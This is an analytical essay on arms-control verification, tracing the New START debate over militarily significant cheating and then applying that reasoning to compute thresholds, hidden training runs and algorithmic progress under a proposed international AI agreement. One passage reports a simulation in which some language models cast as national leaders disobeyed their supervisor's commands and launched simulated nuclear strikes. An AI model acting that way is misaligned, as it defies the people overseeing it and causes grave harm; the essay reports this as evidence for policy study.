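When START expired on 5 December 2009, American inspectors lost the right to visit Russian missile bases. Four months later Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev signed its replacement, New START. It limited each country to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers, whether deployed or not.

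The administration called the treaty effectively verifiable. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *The New START Treaty* (2010) reaches the same conclusion and quotes Paul Nitze's 1988 definition in full. Robert Gates, who had assessed START as Director of Central Intelligence and was by then defence secretary, restated the test in a letter to the committee, writing that the United States had to be able to detect and respond to any militarily significant Russian move beyond the limits "well before such an attempt threatened U.S. national security". James Baker's version for START had mentioned only detection, and Gates restored the requirement to be able to respond. He and his colleagues then argued mainly that Russia could gain very little by cheating, whether or not anyone caught it.

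### Why extra warheads would gain Russia little

On 12 July 2010 the State Department sent Congress its classified report on the treaty's verifiability. In an unclassified section obtained by the Washington Times (2010), the department said the benefits to Russia of cheating or breakout "would appear to be questionable". It said Russian cheating would have "little effect if any" on America's second-strike capability, its ability to retaliate after a surprise attack. A Russian leader would also have to expect the United States to "upload", or put more warheads on missiles and bombers that carry fewer than they can.

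James Miller, a senior Pentagon policy official, told the Senate Armed Services Committee that even large-scale Russian cheating would not affect American submarines at sea or bombers on alert. Gates wrote that the submarines would survive however many warheads Russia had, and that extra Russian warheads would only marginally affect the survival of land-based missiles. The Joint Chiefs, who had given no threshold for militarily significant cheating in 1992, now agreed with Gates that Russia could not cheat to a militarily significant degree, because of both the treaty's verification and the design of American forces.

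The planned force shows how large the American response could be. The United States intended to keep 420 Minuteman missiles with one warhead each, 240 Trident missiles on submarines, and 60 bombers that each counted as one warhead. That left 1,550 − 420 − 60 = 1,070 warheads for the Tridents, or about 4.5 each. A Trident can carry eight warheads and a Minuteman three, so full loads would add 1,690 warheads, 850 on the Tridents and 840 on the Minutemen. *The INF Treaty and New START* (Schneider, 2026) cites a Congressional Budget Office estimate that bringing American strategic forces up to 3,500 warheads would cost only $100 million. But the government would spend that money over several years, so a full upload would be slower than the "rapid" response Gates promised.

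This argument makes Nitze's standard depend more on the resilience of US forces than on detection. If no number of extra Russian warheads could endanger the submarines, a violation never becomes militarily significant, and the treaty meets the timing condition however slow the monitoring is. Under the cheat's calculation from the INF case, Russia also loses without being caught if hidden warheads are worth 10 to it and cost 12 to hide.

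The Senate Foreign Relations Committee added that Russia could get much of the same benefit legally. New START did not limit warheads in storage, spare missiles, or the bombs and cruise missiles that bombers carry, so Russia could openly build a reserve like the American one. Russia's forces were also shrinking for lack of money, and the committee thought a country that already planned to reduce its forces was unlikely to cheat.

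Resilience is a better reason for confidence than trust in Russia's intentions, because the United States controls its own submarines. But the submarines, which would carry about 69 per cent of the permitted warheads, are safe only while they are at sea and Russia cannot find them. The argument also concerns only retaliation, so it would not persuade people who think the nuclear balance matters in other ways.

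### McCain's question

On 20 July Senator John McCain asked General Kevin Chilton, who commanded American nuclear forces, whether he agreed with the State Department that Russian cheating would have little effect. Chilton said he did. McCain then asked "what's the point in having a treaty" if cheating had no consequences. Chilton replied that it would have some effect, but that the United States was in a good position and would detect significant cheating.

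Nitze had made the same complaint about SALT II. Chilton gave the Foreign Relations Committee a better answer, which implied that the treaty's main benefit was reliable information. Without the treaty, he said, the United States would have to guess at Russia's forces, and might build too few weapons or waste money on too many.

But reliable information requires honest declarations. If Russia declared 1,550 warheads and had 2,000, American submarines would be as safe as before, but a planner who believed the declaration would be wrong by 450 warheads and might have done better with an independent estimate. Resilience therefore answers the military objection to weak monitoring but does little to solve the problem of predictability.

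The Senate relied on monitoring as well as resilience. The committee called the treaty effectively verifiable only if the United States gave "a high priority" to using the treaty's inspections and American satellites. The Senate also required the President to certify every year that monitoring was good enough to give timely warning of a Russian breakout.

### Fewer visits and less telemetry

Opponents compared New START with the treaty it replaced. The Heritage Foundation's *New START* (2010) concludes that the new rules could not detect even large-scale cheating.

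| Provision | START | New START |
|---|---|---|
| On-site inspections | At least 28 a year, according to a Russian general | 18 a year |
| Missile-test telemetry | Exchanged for nearly every test | Exchanged for up to five tests a year |
| Encryption of telemetry | Banned, with a few exceptions | Allowed |
| Votkinsk missile factory | Permanent American monitors | 48 hours' notice before a missile leaves |
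| Preparation time before an inspection | 9 hours | 24 hours |
| Warheads on a missile | No more than the number attributed to its type | Any number, within the national total |
| Mobile missiles in storage | Limited | Not limited |

Some of these changes mattered less than they seem. Russia had 24 hours to prepare a site, but it had to stop removing missiles from a base within an hour of learning that inspectors had chosen it. The number of inspections also fell proportionally less than the number of sites. The administration said that START had covered 73 facilities and New START only 27, while Republican senators counted 35 under New START. START allowed 28 inspections a year, or about 0.38 per site. New START allowed 18, or about 0.67 per site by the administration's count and 0.51 by the senators'.

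Greg Thielmann of the Arms Control Association, which supports such treaties, had defended the changes in May in *New START Verification* (Thielmann 2010), arguing that each verification measure should serve a particular limit. START restricted the throw-weight of missiles and the introduction of new types, and analysts needed telemetry to check both. New START contained neither restriction, so its telemetry exchange was only a gesture of openness. He wrote that intelligence about Russian missiles was a useful side benefit but could not justify intrusive measures.

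He also thought the Americans could manage with less help from Moscow. They had learned a great deal from fifteen years of START inspections, and their satellites had improved. He pointed to commercial satellites, whose advertised resolution had improved from 25 metres in 1988 to about 36 centimetres in 2008. Russia had come to resent the American monitors at its Votkinsk factory when it had no comparable American factory to watch, and the Bush administration had already offered to close the monitoring post.

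Thielmann is right that more telemetry would not have helped to verify any of New START's limits. But the United States also needed to know how quickly Russia could exceed them. Paula DeSutter, who headed the State Department's verification bureau from 2002 to 2009, pointed out that telemetry helps analysts work out how many warheads a missile can carry. A missile that carries three warheads and has room for ten is legal under New START, but its owner could add seven more. Less telemetry therefore made it harder to estimate how soon a breakout could become significant.

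Another objection is that the negotiators themselves had removed the limits that would have required more monitoring. Bryan Smith, who analysed the treaty for Kit Bond, the Senate Intelligence Committee's Republican vice chairman, makes this objection in *Verification After the New START Treaty* (2020). He calls the result a "design trade", in which the administration gave up limits on Russian capability for small savings and more flexibility. Monitoring at Votkinsk and its American counterpart had cost the United States $12.4 million a year. Without it, Smith argued, Russia could legally stockpile mobile missiles, secretly make launchers for them in ordinary-looking trailer factories, and bring the two together in a crisis.

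In his scenario the missiles are legal and only the launchers are illegal, so inspectors have much less to find. This is the opponents' strongest example. But Russia was making few missiles at the time and had to notify the United States of each new one that left the factory, so the United States would probably have had some warning of a large stockpile.

### Ten missiles a year

New START's most important innovation was counting the warheads actually on a missile. American inspectors could make ten visits a year to bases with deployed missiles or bombers. At a missile base, the Russians told them how many warheads each missile carried. The inspectors then chose one missile, and the Russians uncovered its front end enough for the inspectors to count the warheads.

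Five Republican senators objected in the committee's minority views that the inspections would cover only about 2 to 3 per cent of the Russian missile force each year. "No one should be under the illusion that we are 'counting' Russian warheads," they wrote. Smith adds that even ten years of inspections that found no violations could not prove that the whole force complied.

Both statements are true, but the percentage is a poor measure of the chance of catching a cheat. What matters is how many missiles the inspectors check and what share of the force breaks the rules. The following illustration is hypothetical. Russia has 500 missiles, and inspectors check ten a year, choosing each at random from the whole force. If 50 missiles carry undeclared extra warheads, each check has about a 10 per cent chance of landing on one, so the chance of catching at least one in a year is

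**1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 0.65**

If only 5 missiles carry extra warheads, the chance of finding one is about 10 per cent. If Russia had 5,000 missiles and 500 of them carried extra warheads, ten checks would still have about a 65 per cent chance of finding one, although the inspectors would see only 0.2 per cent of the force.

The chances of detection improve if the violation continues. The table assumes that each altered missile carries four extra warheads and that inspectors draw a new sample of ten every year.

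| Missiles with extra warheads | Extra warheads | Caught within 1 year | Within 3 years | Within 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | 10% | 26% | 64% |
| 50 | 200 | 65% | 96% | Almost 100% |
| 200 | 800 | 99% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |

When William Perry testified to the Senate about START II, he said a violation would have to reach "many hundreds" of warheads to matter. By that standard, ten checks a year seem fairly good, because the small violations they are bad at catching would not matter.

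But the model leaves out several things, some of which favour a cheat. It assumes that inspectors can recognise an extra warhead. Under New START, a missile could carry any number of warheads, and Russia told inspectors each missile's load only after they had chosen a base. Russia could therefore give true figures at every base inspected and a false national total. Each inspection's findings would match what Russia had declared there. Analysts could discover the fraud only by adding up the findings from different bases, and Russia might say that it had moved warheads between visits.

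An apparent mismatch might also be hard to interpret. The committee gave the example of a missile type in which some missiles carry more warheads than others. If inspectors find the larger number on a missile that the Russians had declared with the smaller number, it could be a clerical mistake. The committee thought that several such findings would suggest systematic cheating but might still not prove it.

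The model also assumes that every check is perfect. During START, Russia's warhead covers had sometimes prevented inspectors from confirming the number of warheads. New START required Russia to demonstrate certain covers before using them, which may have helped. If covers hid the extra warheads in one check out of five, the 65 per cent chance would fall to 57 per cent.

Nor could inspectors really choose from the whole force. Some submarines and mobile launchers would be away on patrol, and mobile missiles in maintenance facilities were exempt from the warhead count. The Heritage Foundation feared that Russia might label whole bases as maintenance facilities. That would have been a very conspicuous trick, and the committee thought it impractical to keep the same missiles out of reach permanently, because equipment needs repair and every crew needs training. Each missile and bomber had a unique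 identifying number, so inspectors could notice if one was always away. (DeSutter called this "verification by paint", since Russia applied the numbers itself and satellites could not read them.)

The model also leaves out factors that would help the inspectors. Suppose the 500 missiles are at ten equal bases and Russia has altered all 50 at one of them. If the inspectors visit each base once a year, they are certain to check an altered missile. Satellites or a human source might also tell them where to look. And a cheat may want a much better chance of escaping detection than the model gives. Given what the United States could do in return, the committee doubted that Russia would violate a central limit unless the chance of being caught was quite low.

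Sampling is less useful against breakout. Russia could obey the treaty for years, pass every inspection, and then load warheads from storage in a crisis. Preparing for this was legal, and according to Smith, American intelligence agencies thought Russia was more likely to do it than to cheat on the warhead limit.

### DeSutter's wider test

DeSutter thought Nitze's test too narrow. DeSutter (2010), in *Verification and the New START Treaty*, separates two questions. A treaty's degree of verifiability depends on whether the United States can detect a violation in time, what the other side can do to prevent that, and whether the treaty is clear enough for anyone to say what a violation is. Whether verification is effective is a broader judgement, and for that she would also consider:

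- how well the other party has kept its earlier agreements;
- how dangerous a violation would be;
- how hard it would be to respond and deny the violator the benefit;
- how far the treaty restricts what the United States can do for itself, especially if the other side may be cheating unseen before a breakout.

The same monitoring system could therefore be effective for a treaty with Britain but not for one with Russia. In DeSutter's worst case, the other party habitually violates treaties, and the treaty is hard to verify, binds the United States tightly, and leaves it unable to restore its security after a violation. She thought such a treaty would do even more harm if people believed it was well verified, because they would neglect other ways of dealing with the threat.

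DeSutter's criteria are close to the "adequate" standard of the 1970s, which also weighed hostility, danger and how easy it would be to respond. Officials in 1992 counted Russia's apparent good intentions in START's favour, so it was consistent to count a poor record against New START. DeSutter cited Iklé's question about what happens after a violation is detected, and her criteria focus more on the response than a debate about sensors does.

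The weakness of DeSutter's test is that it has no rule for combining the criteria, so someone else could use the same list and approve the treaty. New START did badly on compliance history, since the State Department had found several Russian violations of START's inspection rules. If Gates was right about submarines and uploading, it did well on the danger of a violation and the ease of responding to one. DeSutter judged that the treaty was not effectively verifiable, but she said little about those American forces. She worried that cheating becomes more dangerous when each side has fewer weapons, particularly without strong missile defences.

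DeSutter agreed with the administration on one point. She expected few Russian violations because there was "no reason for them to bother cheating". The State Department found this reassuring because cheating would gain Russia nothing against secure American forces. DeSutter meant that the treaty permitted almost everything Russia might want to do. Both explanations can be true, but hers is more damaging to the hope that New START would restrain Russia. Still, a treaty that restrains little can provide inspections and data that a country would not otherwise have. The Senate approved New START on 22 December 2010 by 71 votes to 26.

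The INF Treaty soon showed how much depends on the response to a violation. According to press reports that Schneider cites, the Obama administration began complaining to Moscow in May 2013 about tests of a prohibited ground-launched cruise missile, and it told its NATO allies in January 2014. American officials later identified the missile as the 9M729. Russia denied the violation and deployed the missile anyway, and in August 2019, more than six years after the first complaints, the United States left the treaty. Leaving freed it to build similar missiles but did not remove the Russian ones. American officials gave differing assessments of how much the missile mattered. General Paul Selva, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told Congress in March 2017 that it put most American facilities in Europe at risk, and in July that its deployment at the time gave Russia no advantage in Europe.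 The two remarks are compatible if Russia could already reach the same targets with legal missiles launched from ships and aircraft. If his second remark was correct, Nitze's test required no response. If the missile was significant, the United States detected the violation but failed to deny Russia the benefit.

### After February 2026

American inspections in Russia stopped in March 2020, during the pandemic, and never resumed. In 2021 the two governments extended New START by five years, but in 2022 Russia refused to let inspectors return, and in February 2023 Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation. The United States called the suspension invalid and kept to the numerical limits until the treaty expired in February 2026.

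Schneider, a long-standing critic of the treaty, reports that the State Department said in 2026 that Russia had probably exceeded the central limits more than once in the preceding few years. He suggests that Russia could have used the years without inspections to load extra warheads. The State Department could say only "probably" because the United States had not counted a Russian warhead in six years.

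The United States does not seem to have responded by adding warheads to its own missiles, and in June 2026 Schneider wrote that it apparently still observed the expired limits. That fits the 2010 argument if the excess was too small to affect American submarines, but it also fits the older fear that Washington would hesitate to answer a violation. Nobody had said publicly how many extra Russian warheads would lead the United States to add its own, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether it chose not to respond or could not decide.

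In September 2025 Putin offered to observe the central limits for another year after the treaty expired, without mentioning inspections. Donald Trump declined and called for "a new, improved, and modernized Treaty". Secretary of State Marco Rubio said a successor should reflect the prospect of two nuclear peers, Russia and China. Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary for arms control, said the 2010 limits were no longer relevant when one nuclear power was expanding its arsenal so fast and another had weapons outside the treaty. As Schneider quotes them, the American officials were clear about who and what a new treaty should cover, but did not say what its verification would have to detect, or how soon.

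Schneider, a critic of New START, objects to any limits without verification, because Russia could cheat at little risk while the United States complied. Smith, another critic, wrote in 2020, when the Trump administration was already trying to bring China into arms control, that a treaty covering China and short-range nuclear weapons would need a higher standard of "effective verification" than New START. He wanted to bring back START's counting rules, its full exchange of telemetry and permanent monitors at missile factories. He would ban mobile long-range missiles or, if that wasn't possible, limit those in storage and confine the rest to small areas. For short-range weapons, which are small and easy to hide, he suggested permanent monitors with radiation sensors at the plants that make warheads.

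Most of these measures would make violations easier to detect, but some would have drawbacks for the United States. If each missile counted at its full capacity, the force planned in 2010 would have counted as 240 × 8 + 420 × 3 = 3,180 warheads, about twice New START's limit, however few it actually carried. Washington would have had to accept a much higher ceiling or give up missiles, and with them the ability to upload warheads, which made cheating unattractive. Smith expected the American military to resist. A ban on mobile missiles has a similar drawback for Russia and China. They move missiles around so that an enemy cannot destroy them in a surprise attack, and a ban might make their forces easier to attack as well as easier to count.

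China's build-up also weakens the case officials made in 2010. Two estimates Schneider cites suggest that, with full uploading, the United States could deploy some 900 to 1,100 more strategic warheads than Russia, although he thinks Russia's total is higher. The Biden administration expected China to have more than 1,000 operational warheads by 2030, and Trump has since suggested a faster build-up. If the United States uploads warheads to keep pace with China, it cannot use the same ones to answer a Russian violation. Its submarines could still retaliate against either country, so China's build-up weakens the claim about second-strike forces less than the claim about a large reserve.

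Thielmann's reasons for accepting lighter verification would not apply to a new treaty either. He relied on what Americans had learned from fifteen years of inspections about how Russia bases and operates its missiles. China has never opened its missile bases to American inspectors under such a treaty, and American knowledge of Russia's warhead loads has been going out of date since 2020. A new treaty would probably have to start with a thorough exchange of data and inspections to check it, as START did, before anyone could judge how useful ten visits a year would be. China has so far refused to join the talks.

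## What would count as a militarily significant violation of an AI agreement

No international agreement limits how powerful an AI model a state may build, so no government has had to say how large a violation would matter. Researchers have drafted such agreements. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose one led by the United States and China, but concede that the political will for it does not yet exist. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that wants governments to halt the development of the most capable AI.

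An AI agreement first has to settle what to count, because the same AI model can draft letters or help plan a cyberattack. Officials disagreed during the SALT and START debates about how many missiles mattered, but the purpose of a missile was clear to them.

### What the agreement limits

Most proposals limit training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). More compute generally produces a more capable model, and it requires specialised chips and a lot of electricity, which outsiders can look for. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) defines a compute threshold as the quantity of compute "above which a violation becomes possible". Inspectors can use that threshold to decide which computers to watch, but it doesn't help a government judge which violations would be serious.

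An agreement could also limit the chips a state holds outside monitored sites. Inspectors can count chips much as they count missiles, but the owner of 10,000 undeclared chips might be using them to forecast the weather or to train a forbidden model. The military significance of the chips depends on what the owner uses them for and for how long.

Governments presumably care most about what a model can do, for example whether it could help someone design a biological weapon. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit capabilities directly, but they limit compute instead because nobody can confidently predict what a new model will be able to do before it is trained. A test could therefore reveal a violation only after the model exists.

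A fourth kind of agreement would limit military use. In *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, Lamberth and Scharre (2023) think a complete ban on military AI is unworkable because AI is a general-purpose technology like electricity. They think states could prohibit some applications if the rules were clear and the parties could verify compliance. The test of significance would then be closest to the one in the older treaties, because it would depend on the number of weapons. One drone that illegally chooses its own targets would change very little, but 100,000 of them might decide a battle.

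Nuclear command could be an exception, because a single forbidden system might start a war. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* describes an experiment in which researchers cast twelve language models as national decision-makers. Some disobeyed their supervisor's commands and launched simulated nuclear strikes. A simulation is weak evidence about a real command system, but it is a reason not to wait for many violations.

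### The draft treaty's numbers

The most concrete thresholds come from *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The book argues that artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at every mental task, would kill everyone if developers built it with anything like current methods.

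| Activity | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Training a model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model with more than 10²³ FLOP | Banned |
| Training with 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Developer's state must report it beforehand, and an international agency may monitor or stop it |
| Training with less than 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| Chips with more computing power than 16 H100s together | Only in declared, monitored facilities |

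The H100 is an Nvidia chip that performs nearly 10¹⁵ operations a second. Sixteen of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. According to the annotations, readers should treat all these numbers "only as guesses".

Scher and colleagues use the same figures in their version and explain that, with fairly optimistic settings, 16 H100s would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. So the owner of a legal, unmonitored cluster could easily train a small model but would find it impractical to train a forbidden one.

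The ban starts at 10²⁴ FLOP, a low level that between 50 and 100 models had already exceeded by mid-2025. One was DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model trained with about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Scher and colleagues chose a level at which they did not expect models to be dangerous, to leave room for better algorithms. A secret run of 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP would therefore break the treaty but probably harm nobody. Similarly, under the 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests, which they cite as a precedent, a 160-kiloton test would have been illegal but of little military use.

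The draft partly removes this distinction through a legal presumption that anyone who develops AI above the limits without authorisation is aiming for superintelligence. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee similarly said of START II that all violations are significant, though that view is better justified here because nobody knows where the danger begins, and a developer who hides one run may be preparing a larger one. But the presumption also covers a university team that miscounts its FLOP, so officials would still have to decide which violations deserve an urgent response.

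### A lead over rivals

A violation could matter because it gives one state a lead over the others, for instance in cyberattack or weapons design. The other states might tolerate a modest lead because they already live with such leads.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines the results of 38 tests into one scale of capability. The ten best models scored within about 0.2 units of one another, and the best score was rising by about 0.55 units a year. At that rate, the spread equals a little over four months of progress.

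Models that anyone can download are not far behind either. Some developers publish a model's weights, the billions of numbers that training produces, and others keep them secret. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026 (Edwards and Emberson, *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, 2026). The gap was 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's earlier estimate was three months. These figures may be too low. *How far behind are open models* finds that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two, which would make the current lag perhaps seven or eight months.

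A lead of a few months in test scores gives no military advantage until an army has built the model into its weapons and plans and trained people to use it, much as a hidden SS-20 missile needed a crew. Tolerating a lead of several months therefore seems reasonable if the only concern is the balance between rivals.

However, these lags arise while everyone is advancing, whereas under an agreement to halt, the states that comply would stand still. The Epoch figures imply that the frontier moves about 2 points a month. If governments could tolerate a lead of 8 points, a cheat advancing at that pace would exceed it after four months and keep pulling ahead until the others restarted their own programmes. A secret project with fewer chips would probably advance more slowly. The lead that governments could tolerate depends on how fast they could restart, just as the American tolerance for extra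 Russian warheads under New START depended on how fast the United States could load its own.

### A system dangerous to everyone

Scher and colleagues worry mainly about a different kind of violation, in which a developer builds a system it cannot control. The annotations to the draft treaty compare a single superintelligence, built anywhere, to a mass nuclear exchange.

If that is right, almost no margin is tolerable, because the usual responses to a violation would not work. Under START II, the United States could have offset extra Russian warheads by deploying more of its own, but building a second uncontrollable AI system would only add to the danger from the first. Denying the violator the benefit of its violation, as Paul Nitze's criterion requires, would not help either, because the violator would die with everyone else. Other states would therefore have to act before the system was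 finished.

Deterrence would also change, because a government convinced that superintelligence would kill everyone has no reason to build it. The likely cheats are governments that doubt the danger and expect to gain a decisive lead. They would judge the significance of their violation by the lead it could give them, while their rivals would judge it by the danger to everyone.

How much verification this requires depends heavily on how dangerous one hidden run would be. Suppose such a run has a chance q of producing a catastrophic system, and monitoring leads to the interruption of a share s of hidden runs in time. The remaining risk from one attempt is

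**q × (1 − s)**

Suppose governments will accept a 0.1 per cent risk of catastrophe from a hidden run, and let q be the chance that such a run causes one if it isn't stopped. If q is 10 per cent, they have to stop 99 per cent of hidden runs. If q is 1 per cent, they have to stop 90 per cent, and if q is 0.1 per cent, they don't have to stop any. Scher and colleagues report that many experts put the chance of human extinction from AI at around 10 per cent, but that estimate covers all future advances, not a single run. Two governments could therefore agree on how well a treaty's sensors work and still disagree about whether its verification is adequate, because they estimate q differently.

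One reason to think q is low is that AI progress may depend on many large experiments, so a single run would rarely decide anything. In Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, a University of Chicago researcher reports that his team reviewed past advances, ran small tests of their own, and found that the most important algorithmic advances needed a lot of compute to develop and validate. A hidden project with few chips would then struggle to make such advances. The leading models are also close in capability, which suggests that one successful run seldom puts a developer far ahead.

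Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* considers the opposite possibility. If AI systems could take over AI research, each software improvement might speed up the next, and extremely dangerous capabilities might appear suddenly without any new chips. One hidden model good enough to start this process could then be decisive.

The Chicago findings have the advantage of describing advances that have already happened. But people made those advances, and an automated research project might work differently. A cheat could also use advances that other developers had already paid to discover. The doubts are good reason for a lower estimate of q than MIRI's writers would give, but hardly for an estimate of zero.

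Some people also have doubts because they expect defences to improve alongside attacks. Scher and colleagues reply that some attacks, possibly biological ones, may be cheap to carry out and infeasible to defend against. They consider it overwhelmingly likely that at least one technology will make such an attack possible, which is a strong claim about technologies that do not exist yet.

### How long a hidden run would take

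The time to significance can be worked out for a simple case. Suppose a state hides 10,000 chips. Each can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, about the speed of an H100, and training makes use of 40 per cent of that. Together the chips perform

**10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 4 × 10¹⁸ operations a second**

A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take about 289 days. At the 2025 price, the chips alone would cost a little over $300 million, which many governments could afford.

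This cluster would pass the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in about three days. Other states would then have another 286 days to find the violation and respond if it becomes militarily significant at 10²⁶ FLOP, but almost no time if it becomes significant at 10²⁴. The choice of threshold for significance therefore matters far more here than any likely improvement in the sensors.

The figure of 10²⁶ FLOP is an assumption, and nobody has shown that danger starts there. Epoch AI speculatively estimates that xAI trained Grok 4, released in July 2025, with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The hidden cluster would need almost four years for a run of that size, so with 2025 algorithms, 10,000 chips would not have given a cheater anything beyond what already existed.

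The calculation assumes that the chips never fail and that the first attempt works, and it leaves out the experiments that come before a large run. A real project would probably take longer for these reasons. But the assumed speed is cautious. Scher and colleagues assume that training uses half the chips' capacity and lower-precision arithmetic, which runs faster. With their settings, the run would take about 117 days.

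It is also uncertain how early others could start to detect a violation. If the state has to buy chips and build a data centre after the agreement takes effect, the violation begins long before the run, and others have more time to notice it. If the chips were already hidden when the agreement began, that time starts only when someone switches them on. The Soviet Union could have cheated on the INF Treaty in the same way, by holding back SS-20s it had already built. Scher and colleagues thought in 2025 that large secret state facilities probably did not exist, but warned that this could change as governments came to appreciate the stakes.

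### How fast the requirement falls

The 289-day figure also holds only if algorithms don't improve, but developers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less compute. This table shows the effect of one year of such progress on the hidden cluster.

| Yearly fall in the compute needed | Length of the hidden run after one year | Chips that could do it in 289 days |
|---|---|---|
| None | 289 days | 10,000 |
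| To a third | 96 days | About 3,300 |
| To a sixth | 48 days | About 1,700 |
| To a sixteenth | 18 days | About 600 |
| To a sixtieth | 5 days | About 170 |

The threefold rate comes from a 2024 study, also led by Anson Ho, that used data from 2012 to 2023 and covered only pre-training, the first and longest stage of training. Scher and colleagues use this rate when they warn that, to keep the same assurance, inspectors would each year have to monitor clusters a third as large as the year before.

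In their 2025 paper, Ho and colleagues estimate a sixfold rate with a simple model:

**capability = k × log(training compute) + b**

Here k is how much a model gains from more compute when the developer's methods stay the same, and b reflects the quality of those methods. The researchers estimated k from three families of Llama models, made by Meta, because within each family Meta had used the same methods at different scales. The average was 0.168. Among the leading models, b rose by about 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell each year by a factor of

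**e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6**

This estimate is very uncertain, mostly because k is. The three families gave yearly reductions of roughly 4, 5 and 20 times, and the full range ran from 1 to 50. Looking at the models with the most efficient methods instead of the highest scores gave a central estimate of nine times a year. As k rises from 1 to 50, the estimate for the hidden cluster falls from 289 days to 6.

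MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives much higher figures, based on models from 2023 to 2025. The analysis measured how quickly the smallest amount of compute used to reach various levels of capability fell. The median rate was 16 times a year, which halves the requirement every 2.9 months. A weighted average gave about 60 times a year, or a halving every two months. The analysis also gives a forecast of 20 times for the following year, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 200.

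Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, a co-author of the Ho paper, criticised the method in comments on the full text of the MIRI post. He thought it was unreliable because the rates for individual levels ranged from about 2 to 30,000 times a year. He also thought the result depended on two unusually inefficient models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3. The MIRI writer removed both and still got a median of 16 times and a weighted average of 44. Shah withdrew that objection and agreed that three times a year was too low for this kind of progress. He forecast that within a year a developer would match a DeepSeek model of September 2025 with about a thirteenth of its compute.

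The two estimates also measure somewhat different things. MIRI measured the resources later developers needed to match a capability that someone had already reached. Those developers may have trained a small model on the output of a larger one, a method known as distillation. Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models. The faster rates are therefore relevant to a cheat who wants to copy an existing model, but the slower rates seem a better guide to one who wants to surpass every existing model and so has nothing better to distil from.

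Neither rate is certain to continue. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* warns that different statistical assumptions could change some estimates by close to a factor of ten, and that much of the gain may come from better data rather than better algorithms. Progress can also come in sudden jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut the compute requirement by a factor of 7.2. A discovery of that size would immediately shorten the hidden run from 289 days to 40, perhaps without anyone outside the project knowing.

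### Why a fixed limit loses meaning

A fixed treaty limit of 10²⁵ FLOP on training compute would have banned GPT-4 but allowed a much more capable model less than three years later. According to Epoch AI's data, OpenAI used about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train GPT-4, which was released in March 2023 and scored 126 on Epoch's capabilities index. DeepSeek used about 4.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a fifth as much, to train DeepSeek-V3.2, which was released in December 2025 and scored 146.

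The draft treaty's limit would become less effective in the same way. Suppose a dangerous capability takes 10²⁶ FLOP today, 100 times the limit. If the requirement falls to a third each year, a developer could reach that capability within the limit after about 4.2 years. If it falls to a sixth each year, this would take 2.6 years, and if it falls to a sixteenth, 1.7 years. After that, developing the capability would no longer require violating the compute limit, so even perfect monitoring of large runs would not help prevent it.

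The rule on small clusters would also become less effective. Sixteen H100s take about two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. If the same capability needed a sixteenth as much compute a year later, the cluster's owner could reach it in about 46 days without declaring any chips.

Nuclear inspectors have an easier problem, because physics fixes the minimum amount of plutonium needed for a bomb. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that chips also get cheaper, with the compute a dollar buys growing by a factor of about 1.3 a year. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold over the same year, the cost of that capability falls by a factor of almost four. The paper concludes that the amount of compute under monitoring has to grow or be large from the start.

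An agreement can compensate for better algorithms by lowering its limits. Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023) would let an international agency do this. In an emergency, the draft treaty lets the head of its agency change the thresholds immediately for up to 30 days, after which the agency's executive council has to approve the change. Inspectors would also test permitted models to see whether the limits were still low enough. These procedures seem necessary, but they make it harder to agree in advance on what is significant, because a kind of run that was legal might become a grave violation within months.

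The draft also bans research that would make AI training more efficient, including work on selecting and generating training data. If the ban worked, the time to significance would stay close to 289 days. But it would then depend on whether other states could find a few researchers working in secret, as well as 10,000 chips.

### Violations that need no long training run

A state might cheat with chips that it holds legally. If it diverted 100,000 declared chips of the same speed, it could finish a 10²⁶ FLOP run in 29 days, or in 5 days if the computation required had fallen to a sixth. Other states might notice immediately but have very little time to act. This is the AI equivalent of loading stored warheads onto missiles under New START. Scher and colleagues acknowledge the objection that existing chips make breakout too quick. They write that if governments scrapped the chips and the factories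 that make them, breakout might take a decade or more. They allow the chips to remain mainly so that people can keep using current AI, and because a stricter plan would be harder to win support for.

Modifying an existing model takes even less time. The hidden cluster would reach the draft treaty's limit of 10²³ FLOP for further training in about seven hours. Because anyone can already download open-weight models and start from those, the draft tries to prevent large modifications rather than possession of the models.

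A thief who steals a finished model skips training. If the weights fill one terabyte, copying them over a one-gigabit-per-second connection takes a little over two hours. If each running copy of the model needs 16 chips, 10,000 hidden chips could run 625 copies. The theft may give the thief a lead of only about four months over rivals, because open models have recently reached the same level in about that time. The lead would be longer under a treaty that stopped new open models from appearing. If the model was dangerous to everyone, the important violation may have been the decision to train it.

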